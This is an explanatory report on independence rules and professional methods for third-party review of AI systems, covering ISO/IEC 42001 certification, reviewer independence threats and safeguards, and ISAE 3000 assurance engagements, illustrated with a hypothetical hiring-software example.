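# Independence Rules and Professional Methods for Third-Party Review of AI Systems

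## Who reviews AI systems from outside, and what does independence mean?

In a third-party review of AI, an outside person or organisation (the reviewer) examines an AI system, or the company behind it, and reports a conclusion. Customers, regulators, investors and insurers want these conclusions because they can seldom look for themselves. Companies keep many of the relevant details confidential, and interpreting them takes expertise. Outside reviewers have long done similar work on company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains.

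Third-party review of AI systems is a young trade. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and calls the quality of what the market sells "currently unclear". Third-party firms make up a fairly small part of that market. Reviewers come from older occupations, including product certification, accountancy and software testing. They brought their own rules with them, and they use words like "independent", "audit" and "certified" in different senses.

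### First, second and third party

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards for conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements. *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (ISO/IEC, 2020) classifies this work by the reviewer's relation to the thing under review. If a company sells software for ranking job applicants and its own engineers check the rankings, that is first-party work. If an employer considering buying the software checks them, the work is second-party, because the employer has a user's interest in the result. Third-party work requires a reviewer who is independent of the seller and has no user's interest in the result.

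A consultant whom the company hires to run its internal audits, and who works under its control, is doing first-party work despite being an outsider. A regulator enforcing consumer protection law counts as second-party because it represents users. ISO/IEC warn that who signed a contract with whom does not settle which party a reviewer is.

In *Going pro?*, a discussion paper based on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) class a reviewer as second-party if it has a contract with the company it reviews, and as third-party only if it does not. Under that definition, most certification bodies are second-party, because their clients hire them. Yet ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) expressly classes the certification of a company's AI management as third-party work.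 Groves and colleagues accept that the boundary is blurred in practice and that people call both kinds of review an "independent audit". Certification relies on the ISO/IEC usage, but readers cannot tell from the label "third-party" who paid for the review.

### Four kinds of reviewer

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a management system, product, service or person meets specified requirements. In the AI case, a certification body examines a management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation governs its AI, and issues a certificate if it conforms to the standard ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015) notes that auditors look only at samples, so a certificate does not guarantee complete conformity, and that the client remains responsible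 for conforming. In accreditation, an authoritative body examines the certification body itself and formally finds it competent and impartial.

An assurance practitioner, usually an accountancy firm, gathers evidence about a subject, often a statement by a company's managers, and gives the intended users a conclusion, commonly called an opinion. The practitioner also states whether the conclusion provides "reasonable" assurance or the lower level, "limited" assurance. Practitioners do this work under ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. Their independence rules come from the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). *Alignment of Part 4B of the Code to ISAE 3000 (Revised)* brought the relevant part of that code into line with the standard. IESBA staff (2026) give the example of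 a partner who reports on whether an organisation's internal controls are effective. An opinion on a company's controls over its AI would be the same type of work.

Legislators create another kind of reviewer when they require audits by law. They decide what the auditor must examine and sometimes how to calculate the results. The best-known example for hiring software is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have a recent "bias audit" from an independent auditor. The auditor calculates how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities and produces the report the law requires. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

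Evaluators measure what a model or system does, usually by testing it, and issue findings. ISO/IEC define testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. That definition does not require a pass mark, so a finding may be a number or a description of behaviour. The terms of the work vary widely for frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who give outsiders non-public access typically do so through bespoke contracts, which the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

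These categories describe types of engagement more than types of firm. For example, BSI, the British standards body, both certifies management systems and sells a service that tests algorithms, models and datasets.

People call all four of these things an "audit". Accountants traditionally use the word only for financial statements. ISO/IEC apply it to any process of gathering information and evaluating it objectively against specified requirements. Groves and colleagues observe that people in AI often use it to mean assurance as a whole, and that it covers both technical audits of a system's inputs and outputs and compliance audits of whether a team has completed certain steps. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" more broadly than any one of the four, to mean verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards,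 with deep access to non-public information. A reader therefore learns very little from a press release announcing that a product has "passed an independent audit", because the company selling the applicant-ranking software could honestly publish that announcement about any of the four.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer examines | Measured against | What the reviewer issues | What an employer buying the tool still does not know |
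|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification body | How the company governs its AI: roles, risk assessments, records | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificate | Whether the rankings are accurate or fair |
| Assurance practitioner | The company's statement that a trained person looks at every rejection | A written description of that control | Opinion | Whether that person ever changes the outcome |
| Auditor under Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | The calculation in the city's rules | Statutory report | How the tool treats groups outside the calculation |
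| Evaluator | Rankings of test applications that differ in one detail | A fixed test procedure | Test findings | How the company would handle a fault, or what the next update will change |

Suppose the software marks people down for having graduated before 2000. The certificate could still be correct, since the company has working processes for managing risk. The opinion could also be correct, because a trained person looks at every rejection. The statutory report could show even rates for men and women and for every racial group, because the city's calculation doesn't include age. Only an evaluator who thought to vary the graduation year would find the fault, and that test wouldn't show whether the company investigates complaints. The reviewers reach different results because they answer different questions, not because any of them is biased or careless.

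### Why criteria come first

Criteria are the requirements or benchmarks against which a reviewer judges the subject. Under ISO/IEC, someone must define them before an audit begins so that the auditor can gather the relevant information. Independence is a second reason to define them first. It means keeping outside interests from distorting a judgement, and that judgement is always about whether a subject meets a criterion, so without criteria there is no judgement to protect.

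Two reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a company's hiring software is "fair". One might compare the shares of men and women it recommends and answer yes, while the other compares how well its scores predict each group's later performance and answers no. If it then emerged that the company had paid the first reviewer handsomely, no one could show that the money had influenced the reviewer's answer, because there was never an agreed answer to compare it with.

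Even with fixed criteria, a review depends on who chose them. A reviewer with no ties to a company can truthfully confirm that its software meets a test the company wrote in order to pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves, not only validate approaches that companies have preselected. This guards against tests chosen to suit the company, but it also lets the reviewer's own leanings influence the result more. Accountants have formal tests of whether criteria are suitable for an engagement.

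The standards that reviewers judge against are often the weakest part of AI review. The UK government found that technical standards were still being developed, so it was unclear which ones AI systems, or the people assuring them, should have to meet. Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by reporting what happened in a test and leaving the verdict to others, but they still need to set their procedure beforehand.

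### Independence of mind and in appearance

The fullest account of independence comes from accountancy. The international code of ethics for accountants (IESBA, 2025) distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion without being affected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts and circumstances so significant that a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the reviewer's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. This third party is hypothetical and need not be an accountant, but understands the work, is impartial, and weighs everything the accountant knew or could reasonably have been expected to know.

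A reviewer can have independence of mind without independence in appearance, or the reverse. A reviewer whose husband holds shares in the hiring-software company may be rigorous but would still fail the appearance test. Another reviewer, with no ties to anyone, may want AI hiring to succeed so much that she explains away each bad result. She appears independent but lacks independence of mind. The International Federation of Accountants writes in *Exploring the IESBA Code* that "independence of mind is not enough". People who rely on a report cannot inspect its author's state of mind, but they can find out about shareholdings and fees. One weakness of the appearance test is that accountants apply it to their own cases, so it is only as strict as the outsider they imagine judging them.

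The ISO/IEC standards define independence more narrowly, as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. They use "impartiality" for the broader idea, defined as objectivity about the outcome of the assessment. What accountants call independence is roughly what certification bodies call impartiality, and freedom from control is one way to achieve it. A certification body that nobody controls may still be partial because it cannot afford to lose a client.

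Appearance matters in conformity assessment too. In ISO's 2005 drafting guide for its own committees, *Conformity assessment — Impartiality — Principles and requirements*, impartiality meant the "actual and perceived presence of objectivity". Under ISO/IEC's 2015 standard for certification bodies, a body must be both impartial and perceived as impartial for its certificates to give confidence.

### Five threats

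A threat to independence is a circumstance that could bias judgement, whether or not it has done so. IESBA sorts threats into five categories.

Self-interest is the most obvious threat to independence. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one AI developer, and hopes for early access to that developer's next model, has a reason to write a lenient report. ISO/IEC concede that even the usual arrangement in certification, where the client pays, is a potential threat of this type.

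Self-review occurs when people judge their own work or their colleagues'. If a consulting firm designs the bias controls for a company's hiring software and later audits them, it can't report that the controls are poor without criticizing its own work.

Advocacy means promoting a client's position to the point where objectivity suffers. If rejected applicants sued the software company, and a firm appeared as the company's expert witness and then reported on the same software, the firm would have to contradict in its report what it had argued in court. The list of threats in ISO/IEC's 2015 standard for certification bodies does not name advocacy, but it is expressly open-ended, and the 2005 drafting guide did include advocacy. The guide's sixth entry was competition, which arises when, for example, a technical assessor is a rival of the company under assessment. This could easily occur in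 AI, where a person qualified to test a model may well work for a model developer.

A team that has tested every release from one developer for three years may, out of familiarity, accept an engineer's explanation of a strange result when a newcomer would have rerun the test. ISO observed in 2005 that this familiarity threat is harder to manage in laboratories and product certification, because few people with the necessary expertise are available. Frontier AI also has a shortage of qualified reviewers.

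Intimidation covers real or perceived pressure. IFAC describes a chief executive who threatens to dismiss the audit firm if it spends extra time on some overseas transactions. A developer can apply milder pressure by hinting that an evaluator who publishes an awkward finding will not see the next model before release. IESBA notes that one circumstance may create several threats, and this hint works as intimidation only because the evaluator has a self-interest in access.

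### Safeguards

When a reviewer finds a threat above an acceptable level, IESBA allows three responses: ending the circumstance that causes it, applying a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, or refusing the work. IESBA uses the word "safeguard" only for the second kind of measure. Others use it for any measure that removes or reduces a threat, and the common safeguards in this broader sense fall into five types.

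The bluntest measure is prohibition. Auditors may not hold a financial interest in a company whose accounts they audit because, as IFAC explains, no lesser measure would reduce the threat to an acceptable level. For AI certifiers, the main bans concern advice. India's accreditation board for certification bodies, NABCB, examines applicants using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which reproduces these bans from the ISO/IEC standard. A certifier may not act as a consultant by giving a client advice specific to its company, recommend particular solutions for the client's AI systems, or carry out its internal audits, even under another name. It may still give general information. Under ISO/IEC's 2015 standard, a certification body could explain what a requirement means, but preparing the client's manuals or procedures counted as consultancy.

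A cooling-off period is a temporary ban, as in ISO's example of a quality manager who joins a certification body and should not audit the former employer for at least two years. Brundage and colleagues want such periods in both directions, since an auditor hoping for a job at an AI company can have a conflict of interest, as can one who has just left. It is unclear how long the period should be in AI. After two years, the systems a person worked on may well be out of use, but the person may still have friends at the company and own its shares.

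Firms can also protect independence through how they assign staff. The ISO guide recommended that the people who decide on conformity be different from those who gathered the evidence, and that assessors rotate among clients. Accounting firms commonly have a knowledgeable colleague who took no part in the work check it. These measures help reduce the risks of assessors becoming too familiar with clients and of individuals reviewing their own work. They do much less to limit the influence of a large fee, because everyone at the firm has a stake in it.

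Disclosure lets readers allow for a threat to independence but does not remove it. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships between auditors and the companies they audit. Their own paper lists its authors' employers under the title, which is a modest disclosure of a similar kind. Several of the authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, and a reader may want to know that when weighing a proposal for more outside scrutiny.

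The last type is oversight by someone else. ISO/IEC require a certification body to consult interested parties on matters that affect its impartiality, without letting any single interest predominate. Accreditation adds an examiner from outside the body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). In 2025, the UK government looked at certifications of individuals' competence in AI assurance and found that none came from an organisation UKAS had accredited.

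## What must a body do to certify how a company manages AI?

A body that certifies how companies manage AI works with three standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, contains the requirements for the company. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for certifiers of any management system, such as one for quality, the environment or information security. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers that work on AI, who have to meet both sets of rules (ISO, 2025).

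The general rules replaced separate accreditation requirements for different fields. According to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an article from the American standards institute ANSI, those requirements were in separate documents before 2006, and expectations of auditors varied between sectors and regions. A similar concern motivated the AI supplement. BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, citing a shortage of qualified auditors and AI developers that sell assurance services. BSI itself sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, so it gains when buyers distrust unchecked competitors, but the UK government also had doubts about quality.

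The supplement covers only the certification of AI management systems. Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at the accountancy institute ICAEW, notes in its *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that people sometimes wrongly assume the supplement applies to every AI audit.

### What the company has to show

ISO 42001 has ten clauses and four annexes, according to *ISO 42001 Explained*, a guide by the certifier DQS. Annex A lists 38 reference controls, such as testing a system before release or giving staff a way to report concerns.

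In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, Manimbo and Sigman (2026) draw on their experience at Schellman, an American certifier, to explain the order of a company's work. The company first identifies its role, such as developer or user of AI. It then assesses the impact of its AI systems on people, works out the risks that follow, and keeps a register of them. Finally, it selects controls and justifies the selection in a document called the statement of applicability.

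The impact assessment is the part closest to the AI system itself. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025) advises companies to consider how each intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, including their right not to suffer discrimination. The company compares the results with thresholds and draws up a plan if it misses them. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't supply those thresholds, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has to decide for itself how large a gap between older and younger applicants it will tolerate.

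The company therefore helps set the criteria for its own audit, which under ISO/IEC 17021-1 include both the standard and the processes and documents the company has developed to meet it. This makes sense for a standard that has to fit both hospitals and advertising agencies, but it means that two certified companies may have committed to very different things.

The company also proposes the scope. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four named services. One of ISOQAR's model scope statements covers a single platform for checking and reporting sales data, which only certain managers in two teams use. The certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the company has addressed its dependence on anything outside it, such as a shared database. But a company with several AI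 products can seek certification for just one, so buyers need to check that the certificate names the product they are buying.

### Keeping advice and certification apart

The general rules apply the bans on giving clients specific advice and on doing their internal audits to the certifier's own auditors, every other part of the same legal entity, and any entity the certifier controls. European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021) interprets the ban on advice so broadly that an accredited certifier may not even help a testing laboratory write the manual it needs for its own accreditation. The checklist that NABCB uses to examine certifiers reproduces most of the clauses of both standards.

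ISO/IEC 42006 widens the ban, so that a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Serving as a client's external data protection officer counts as advice. These fields overlap so much in practice that a ban on AI advice alone would have been easy to evade.

A certifier must wait two years before certifying a management system if it carried out the system's internal audits or if a related consultancy advised the client on it. An individual who advised the client must also stay out of its certification for two years. ISO/IEC call this gap a "recognized mitigation" of the threat, meaning that it reduces the threat but may not remove it. To apply the rule, the certifier asks applicants whether anyone advised them on the management system and, if so, who. It also requires its staff to disclose any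 conflict of interest they know of.

ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to outsource any part of certification against ISO/IEC 42001, whereas the general rules only forbid outsourcing audits to a management system consultancy. Certifiers can still hire individuals. For example, a certifier without a specialist in speech recognition can contract one for a particular audit, provided that the specialist agrees in writing to the certifier's rules on confidentiality and impartiality and discloses any ties to the client.

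The certifier needs a documented process for threats that no specific ban covers. It must identify the risks that arise from sources such as its ownership, finances, staff and marketing, show how it eliminates or minimises each one, and have top management judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the certifier must refuse the work, as it would if its own subsidiary applied for a certificate. The certifier must also consult interested parties. These can include its own clients as well as regulators and consumer groups, so the rule against any single interest predominating is important.

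The rules are much vaguer about money. A certifier must show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but neither standard caps the share of its income from any one client. ISO/IEC 42006 does require liability cover in proportion to its clients' turnover, which makes a careless certificate for a large company expensive to insure.

Several activities remain open to certifiers:

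- They may teach public courses if they stick to generic, publicly available information. A course for one client's staff does not qualify.
- They may visit a client beforehand to settle the scope of the audit and find out whether the client is ready. The visit must not serve as a reason to shorten the audit.
- They may point out opportunities for improvement, so long as they do not recommend specific solutions.

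In the hiring case, an auditor could record that the company's impact assessment leaves out applicants' age, but would not be allowed to tell the company to remove graduation year from the data the software uses, or even suggest what caused the omission. The difference can be small, because a precise description of a fault often shows how to fix it.

### Who may audit

ISO/IEC 42006 puts numbers on competence. Every auditor needs:

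- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a minimum of one year's work with AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- experience from the last five years of at least ten audit days or three complete management system audits, under a more senior auditor's supervision.

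The audit experience can come from another field, such as quality management. A team leader must also have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management system audits, and must have learned under an auditor who has conducted at least three against ISO/IEC 42001. Because the standard is new and few auditors have that experience, three information security audits can replace the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication. A company that undergoes certification in December 2026 may therefore get a team leader whose previous audits were all about information security.

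Each auditor must know the basic concepts of AI and the client's line of business. The team must also understand machine learning methods, bias, data quality and all the controls in Annex A, but its members can divide this knowledge among themselves. According to ICAEW, this is because the work calls for technical, legal, ethical and auditing skills that one person seldom has. Technical experts may help, but they cannot act as auditors and an auditor must accompany them.

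The requirement of one year of experience with AI looks like the weak point. As worded, it seems to admit someone who spent the year buying AI systems or writing policies about them and has never tested one. The certifier must set further criteria for each technical area, such as image recognition or fraud detection, so a good certifier will ask for more. How much more is largely up to the certifier and its accreditor.

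### From application to decision

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the company will withhold any relevant information as confidential or sensitive, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then judges whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit cannot start until they agree on access.

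This rule prevents a certifier from issuing a full certificate after a partial audit. But it gives the certifier no automatic right to see source code, and the certifier making the judgement loses its fee, or at least waits for it, if it answers no. The certificate does not have to state what the client withheld.

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and check whether the company is ready for stage 2. This visit usually lasts two days, according to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. The auditors report any concerns in writing, and the certifier reviews the report before stage 2 begins.

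In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview people, watch work being done and inspect records, usually taking samples. At the hiring-software company, they might pick five releases of the ranking software and ask for the test results and approval of each.

If the company fails to meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. The company must then find the cause and propose a correction. The certifier may grant the certificate once it has accepted the company's plan for correcting a minor nonconformity, but for a major one it must first verify that the company has made the correction and that it works. If the certifier cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage before anyone can recommend certification.

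The auditors recommend a certification decision, but people who took no part in the audit make it. ISO/IEC 42006 requires anyone who reviews the audit report to have the same qualifications as an auditor. The person who makes the decision can be more of a generalist if someone else reviewed the report.

### How long the auditors spend

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 (separate from the Annex A of controls in ISO/IEC 42001) contains binding rules on audit time. According to NSAI, Ireland's standards body and itself a certifier, the certifier counts the people involved in the AI life cycle to get a base time, then adjusts it by percentages for factors such as regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide by the audit firm Sensiba, gives the base figures, some of which are below.

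| People working on AI | Producer (days) | Developer, provider or user (days) | Several roles (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Suppose the hiring-software company has 34 people who work full time on the software, including engineers, testers and a risk manager, and 12 who work on it half time. Sensiba counts part-timers by their hours, so the total is 34 + 6 = 40. If the company designs, builds, tests and deploys the software, it is a producer and the base time is 8.5 days. Hiring is a sensitive use, and if the certifier added 20 per cent for that (a figure invented for this example), the audit would take 8.5 × 1.2 = 10.2 days.

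The company's role greatly affects the base time. ISOQAR's list of roles treats "developer" as a subcategory of "producer", yet a company of this size that counted only as a developer would have a base time of 6 days, almost a third less. The certifier has to identify the role itself rather than simply accept the company's label.

Headcount is also only a rough guide to how much harm a system could do. A firm of ten whose software ranks millions of applicants starts at 5 days of audit time, while a firm of 150 whose software ranks a few thousand starts at 13. The percentage adjustments have to account for the difference in potential harm. Headcount measures how many people and records an auditor has to examine, so it is a reasonable basis for planning an audit of a management system but would be an odd way to plan a test of the software.

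### Surveillance and renewal

A certificate lasts three years. The certifier must return at least once in each calendar year before the renewal year, and the first visit must come within 12 months of the certification decision. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, these surveillance audits take a third as long as the initial audit, and auditors often look at only a sample of the controls. For the hiring-software company, a surveillance audit would take roughly three days a year. Surveillance audits must cover the company's internal audits, its handling of complaints, any changes, and progress on earlier nonconformities. AWS had its first surveillance audit in November 2025 and reported that the auditors had no findings.

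The safeguard of separating auditing from deciding is looser in these years, just as auditors and client are getting to know each other. If the team leader reaches a positive conclusion, the certifier may keep the certificate in force without a second person's decision, as long as it monitors its auditors' reports and brings in someone else for any major nonconformity.

In the third year, a recertification audit examines the whole management system again before the certificate expires. Between visits, the company must tell the certifier without delay about matters that could affect the management system, such as a new owner or the departure of key technical staff. Retraining a ranking model may not count as such a matter if the procedures around it stay the same. Whether yearly visits are frequent enough is a more pressing question for AI agents.

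Outsiders, such as rejected applicants, can also complain to the certifier, which must then consider whether the company's management system is working and may carry out an audit at short notice. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company has seriously or persistently failed to meet the requirements, and must withdraw it or narrow its scope if the company doesn't fix the problem in time. Few applicants will know that the certifier exists, though, so complaints probably depend on lawyers, journalists and campaign groups.

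### Why the certificate is not a product label

Every certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The company may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that could suggest product conformity. Packaging may carry a plain statement that the company has a certified management system, if the statement names the company, the standard and the certifier.

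The hiring-software company may announce that a certifier has certified its AI management system, but it may not advertise a "certified ranking engine", because nobody has judged the engine against requirements for such a product. Even honest wording can mislead. AWS described its certificate as being for AI services and listed them by name, so a hurried reader could suppose that the services themselves had passed a test. The list only shows which services the management system covers.

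ISO/IEC 17065 is the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Under it, the certifier evaluates the product itself against set requirements. Before the hiring software could be certified, someone would have to write those requirements, such as a limit on how far an applicant's rank may move when only the graduation year changes. The certifier would then need test results for the software and would have to consider whether they still held after a major update. ISO (2025) notes that a product scheme can take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid checking the same things twice, and that ISO/IEC 17030 also applies if the scheme awards a mark. An employer would learn more about the rankings from product certification, but product requirements are harder to agree on than management procedures.

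### What the certificate tells a buyer about behaviour

Read literally, the standards imply that an employer can learn very little from a certificate for a company's management about whether its software ranks people fairly. According to ISO, certification demonstrates that a management system conforms to requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's own policy and objectives, and works in practice. These all concern the organisation rather than the software. Auditors must use interviews, observation and records, but they don't have to run the software.

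Defenders of the standard reply that behaviour has organisational causes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001* traces many AI failures to unclear accountability, weak oversight, gaps in data governance and a lack of monitoring. The graduation-year fault fits this account quite well. The software may have picked up the pattern from past hiring decisions, but the fault reached customers because nobody at the company was responsible for looking for it. A serious impact assessment would probably have covered age, and an auditor who knew the hiring business should notice if age was missing.

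ISO/IEC 42006 also requires auditors to determine whether the company has achieved the objectives it set for its AI management. The audit team must be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. For example, if the company had fifty complaints from older applicants on file and no one had acted on them, a competent team would want to find out why.

How much a buyer can learn from a certificate therefore depends on what the company promised. One vendor might promise to rerun every release with the graduation years changed, and to hold back any release in which ranks move by more than a set margin, while another promises to "review fairness annually". Both could earn the certificate. It would be decent indirect evidence about the first vendor's rankings, because auditors have sampled the records of those tests, but close to no evidence about the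 second's. The two certificates would look much alike, but each must identify the version of the statement of applicability behind it. A buyer can ask the vendor for that statement, and for its objectives and thresholds, and will learn more from them than from the certificate. The certifier must keep these confidential, so the buyer needs the vendor's consent to see them.

Even the organisational argument needs evidence. If it is right, certified companies should have fewer or less serious failures than similar companies without a certificate. A simple comparison would not prove the argument, because careful companies may be more likely to apply.

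The objection is strongest for general-purpose models. Manimbo and Sigman include frontier model providers among the organisations that adopt ISO/IEC 42001. A company that ranks job applicants can list nearly everything its software is supposed to do and check each item, but the developer of a frontier model cannot foresee most of what its customers will ask for. Even a diligent impact assessment therefore leaves much of the model's behaviour unexamined, and an auditor can confirm only that the developer followed its procedures for the behaviour it did foresee.

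## What must a practitioner do to give an assurance opinion on AI?

Unlike a certifier of AI management, an assurance practitioner can report on anything that people can identify and measure consistently. That can include the software itself, such as how often it recommends older applicants. But the practitioner often has no ready-made standard to judge against, and must find out whether usable criteria exist before taking the work.

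The international rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a general standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). American accountants follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, the core American sections are based on ISAE 3000. These are AT-C 105 on common concepts, AT-C 205 on examinations and AT-C 210 on reviews. An "examination" gives reasonable assurance and a "review" gives limited assurance. Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* explains that an accountant who performs an examination must comply with both AT-C 105 and AT-C 205. AICPA has proposed new versions of these sections, and its *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026) sets a comment deadline of 30 June 2026.

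### The parties

Every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the subject, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the result. Someone must also measure the subject against the criteria, and someone must engage the practitioner. The hiring-software company would probably be the responsible party, do the measuring and pay the practitioner, while the employers who buy its software would be the intended users. Rejected applicants also have a lot at stake, but a practitioner may limit the intended users to major stakeholders with common interests.

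In an attestation engagement, the practitioner gives an opinion on measurements the company has made, such as a published table of selection rates (the share of each group's applicants that the software recommends). In a direct engagement, the practitioner calculates the rates. According to CPA Academy, the American standard for direct examinations, AT-C 206, lets the accountant proceed without a written assertion from the company.

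A clean opinion on the table confirms that its figures are right, but readers can easily mistake it for approval of what the figures show. The practitioner looks for misstatements, which are differences between what the company reported and what a proper measurement would show. If the software recommends 30 per cent of younger applicants and 12 per cent of older ones, and the table gives exactly those figures, the practitioner will give a clean opinion whether or not the gap is acceptable.

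### Conditions for accepting the work

The practitioner must have a competent team and no reason to expect a breach of the independence rules. ISAE 3000 then sets these preconditions:

- The parties' roles are suitable.
- The subject is identifiable, and people can measure it consistently.
- The criteria are suitable, and the intended users will have access to them.
- The practitioner expects to obtain the necessary evidence.
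- The conclusion will appear in a written report.
- The engagement has a rational purpose.

Access to the criteria is an advantage over certification, where a buyer needs the vendor's consent to see the thresholds behind a certificate. The condition about purpose gives practitioners a reason to refuse some dubious work. They may consider whether the client wants to use their name inappropriately, and what the client has left out. For example, a careful practitioner would decline if the hiring-software company had five products and wanted an opinion only on the one with even selection rates, so that it could advertise "independently assured AI".

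If a precondition is missing and the client won't fix this, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. In that case, the report must not mention ISAE 3000. The practitioner must also refuse the work if the client restricts it so much that no conclusion seems possible.

Problems that emerge later affect the conclusion. The practitioner gives a qualified conclusion if the information is sound "except for" a stated matter, an adverse conclusion if it is materially wrong, and a disclaimer if they cannot reach a conclusion. A reader of an assurance report can therefore learn that the company withheld important evidence, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not have to show.

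### Five tests of suitable criteria

The hiring-software company might want a practitioner to confirm the claim "our model is fair" or the claim "we computed selection rates by method M on data D". Here, method M divides the number of recommended applicants in each group by the number who applied, and data D is every application that the company's customers received in 2025.

| Test | What it requires | "Our model is fair" | "We computed selection rates by method M on data D" |
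|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The resulting information helps users make decisions | No measurement, so no information to use | Useful if the applicants in D resemble the employer's own |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing that could affect those decisions | Nobody can tell what the claim leaves out | Met only if M covers the groups that matter to employers, such as age groups |
| Reliability | Different practitioners get reasonably consistent results | One compares selection rates, another the accuracy of scores, and they disagree | Anyone with M and D gets the same figures |
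| Neutrality | The information is free from bias | The company can choose the meaning that suits its results | Met if nobody chose M or D to hide bad results |
| Understandability | Users can understand the information | Each employer reads "fair" differently | Met if the report explains M plainly |

The claim of fairness fails because it contains no criteria. ISAE 3000 rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria. Limited assurance would not help, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are unsuitable for limited assurance too. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, likewise concludes that nobody can audit the claim that a system is fair, but that a practitioner could audit a claim about selection rates within a defined tolerance. The company could claim, for instance, that no age group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of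 the highest group's. Employers would still have to decide whether that is what they mean by fair.

The claim about selection rates can pass all five tests, but precision alone is not enough. If the company had left out the three months in which the software marked older people down, two practitioners would still get the same figures from the remaining data. Under ISAE 3000, criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report.

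Practitioners may presume that criteria set by law, or by recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process, are suitable if they are relevant to users and nothing indicates otherwise. Brown observes that most criteria for AI are still specific to one engagement, so practitioners have to do more to establish that the criteria are suitable.

### Levels of assurance and agreed-upon procedures

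With reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk with limited assurance, but must still raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

Suppose the company wants assurance on its selection rates for 2025. To give reasonable assurance, the practitioner must understand the company's controls over producing the figures, and must do more than ask staff whether those controls exist. The practitioner might follow a sample of applications from customers' records into the data, recompute every rate, and test whether the logging system ever loses applications. For limited assurance, the practitioner might only need to interview the engineers, compare the rates with those for 2024, and recompute one month's rates. But if that month had only half the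 usual number of applications, the practitioner would have to keep investigating until they could tell whether the figures were materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect users' decisions.

The results read differently. These examples are invented, but the two conclusions follow the forms that ISAE 3000 requires:

- Reasonable assurance: "In our opinion, the company computed its 2025 selection rates, in all material respects, by method M on data D."
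- Limited assurance: "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe the company's 2025 selection rates depart materially from method M on data D."
- Agreed-upon procedures: "We recomputed the rates for March and October. For October, our figures differed from the company's in two age groups."

Limited assurance covers a wide range, up to just below reasonable assurance, and practitioners do not usually quantify it. Two reports with the same wording may rest on very different amounts of work, so a limited assurance report must summarise the procedures and state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. A client cannot switch from reasonable to limited assurance merely because the evidence was insufficient.

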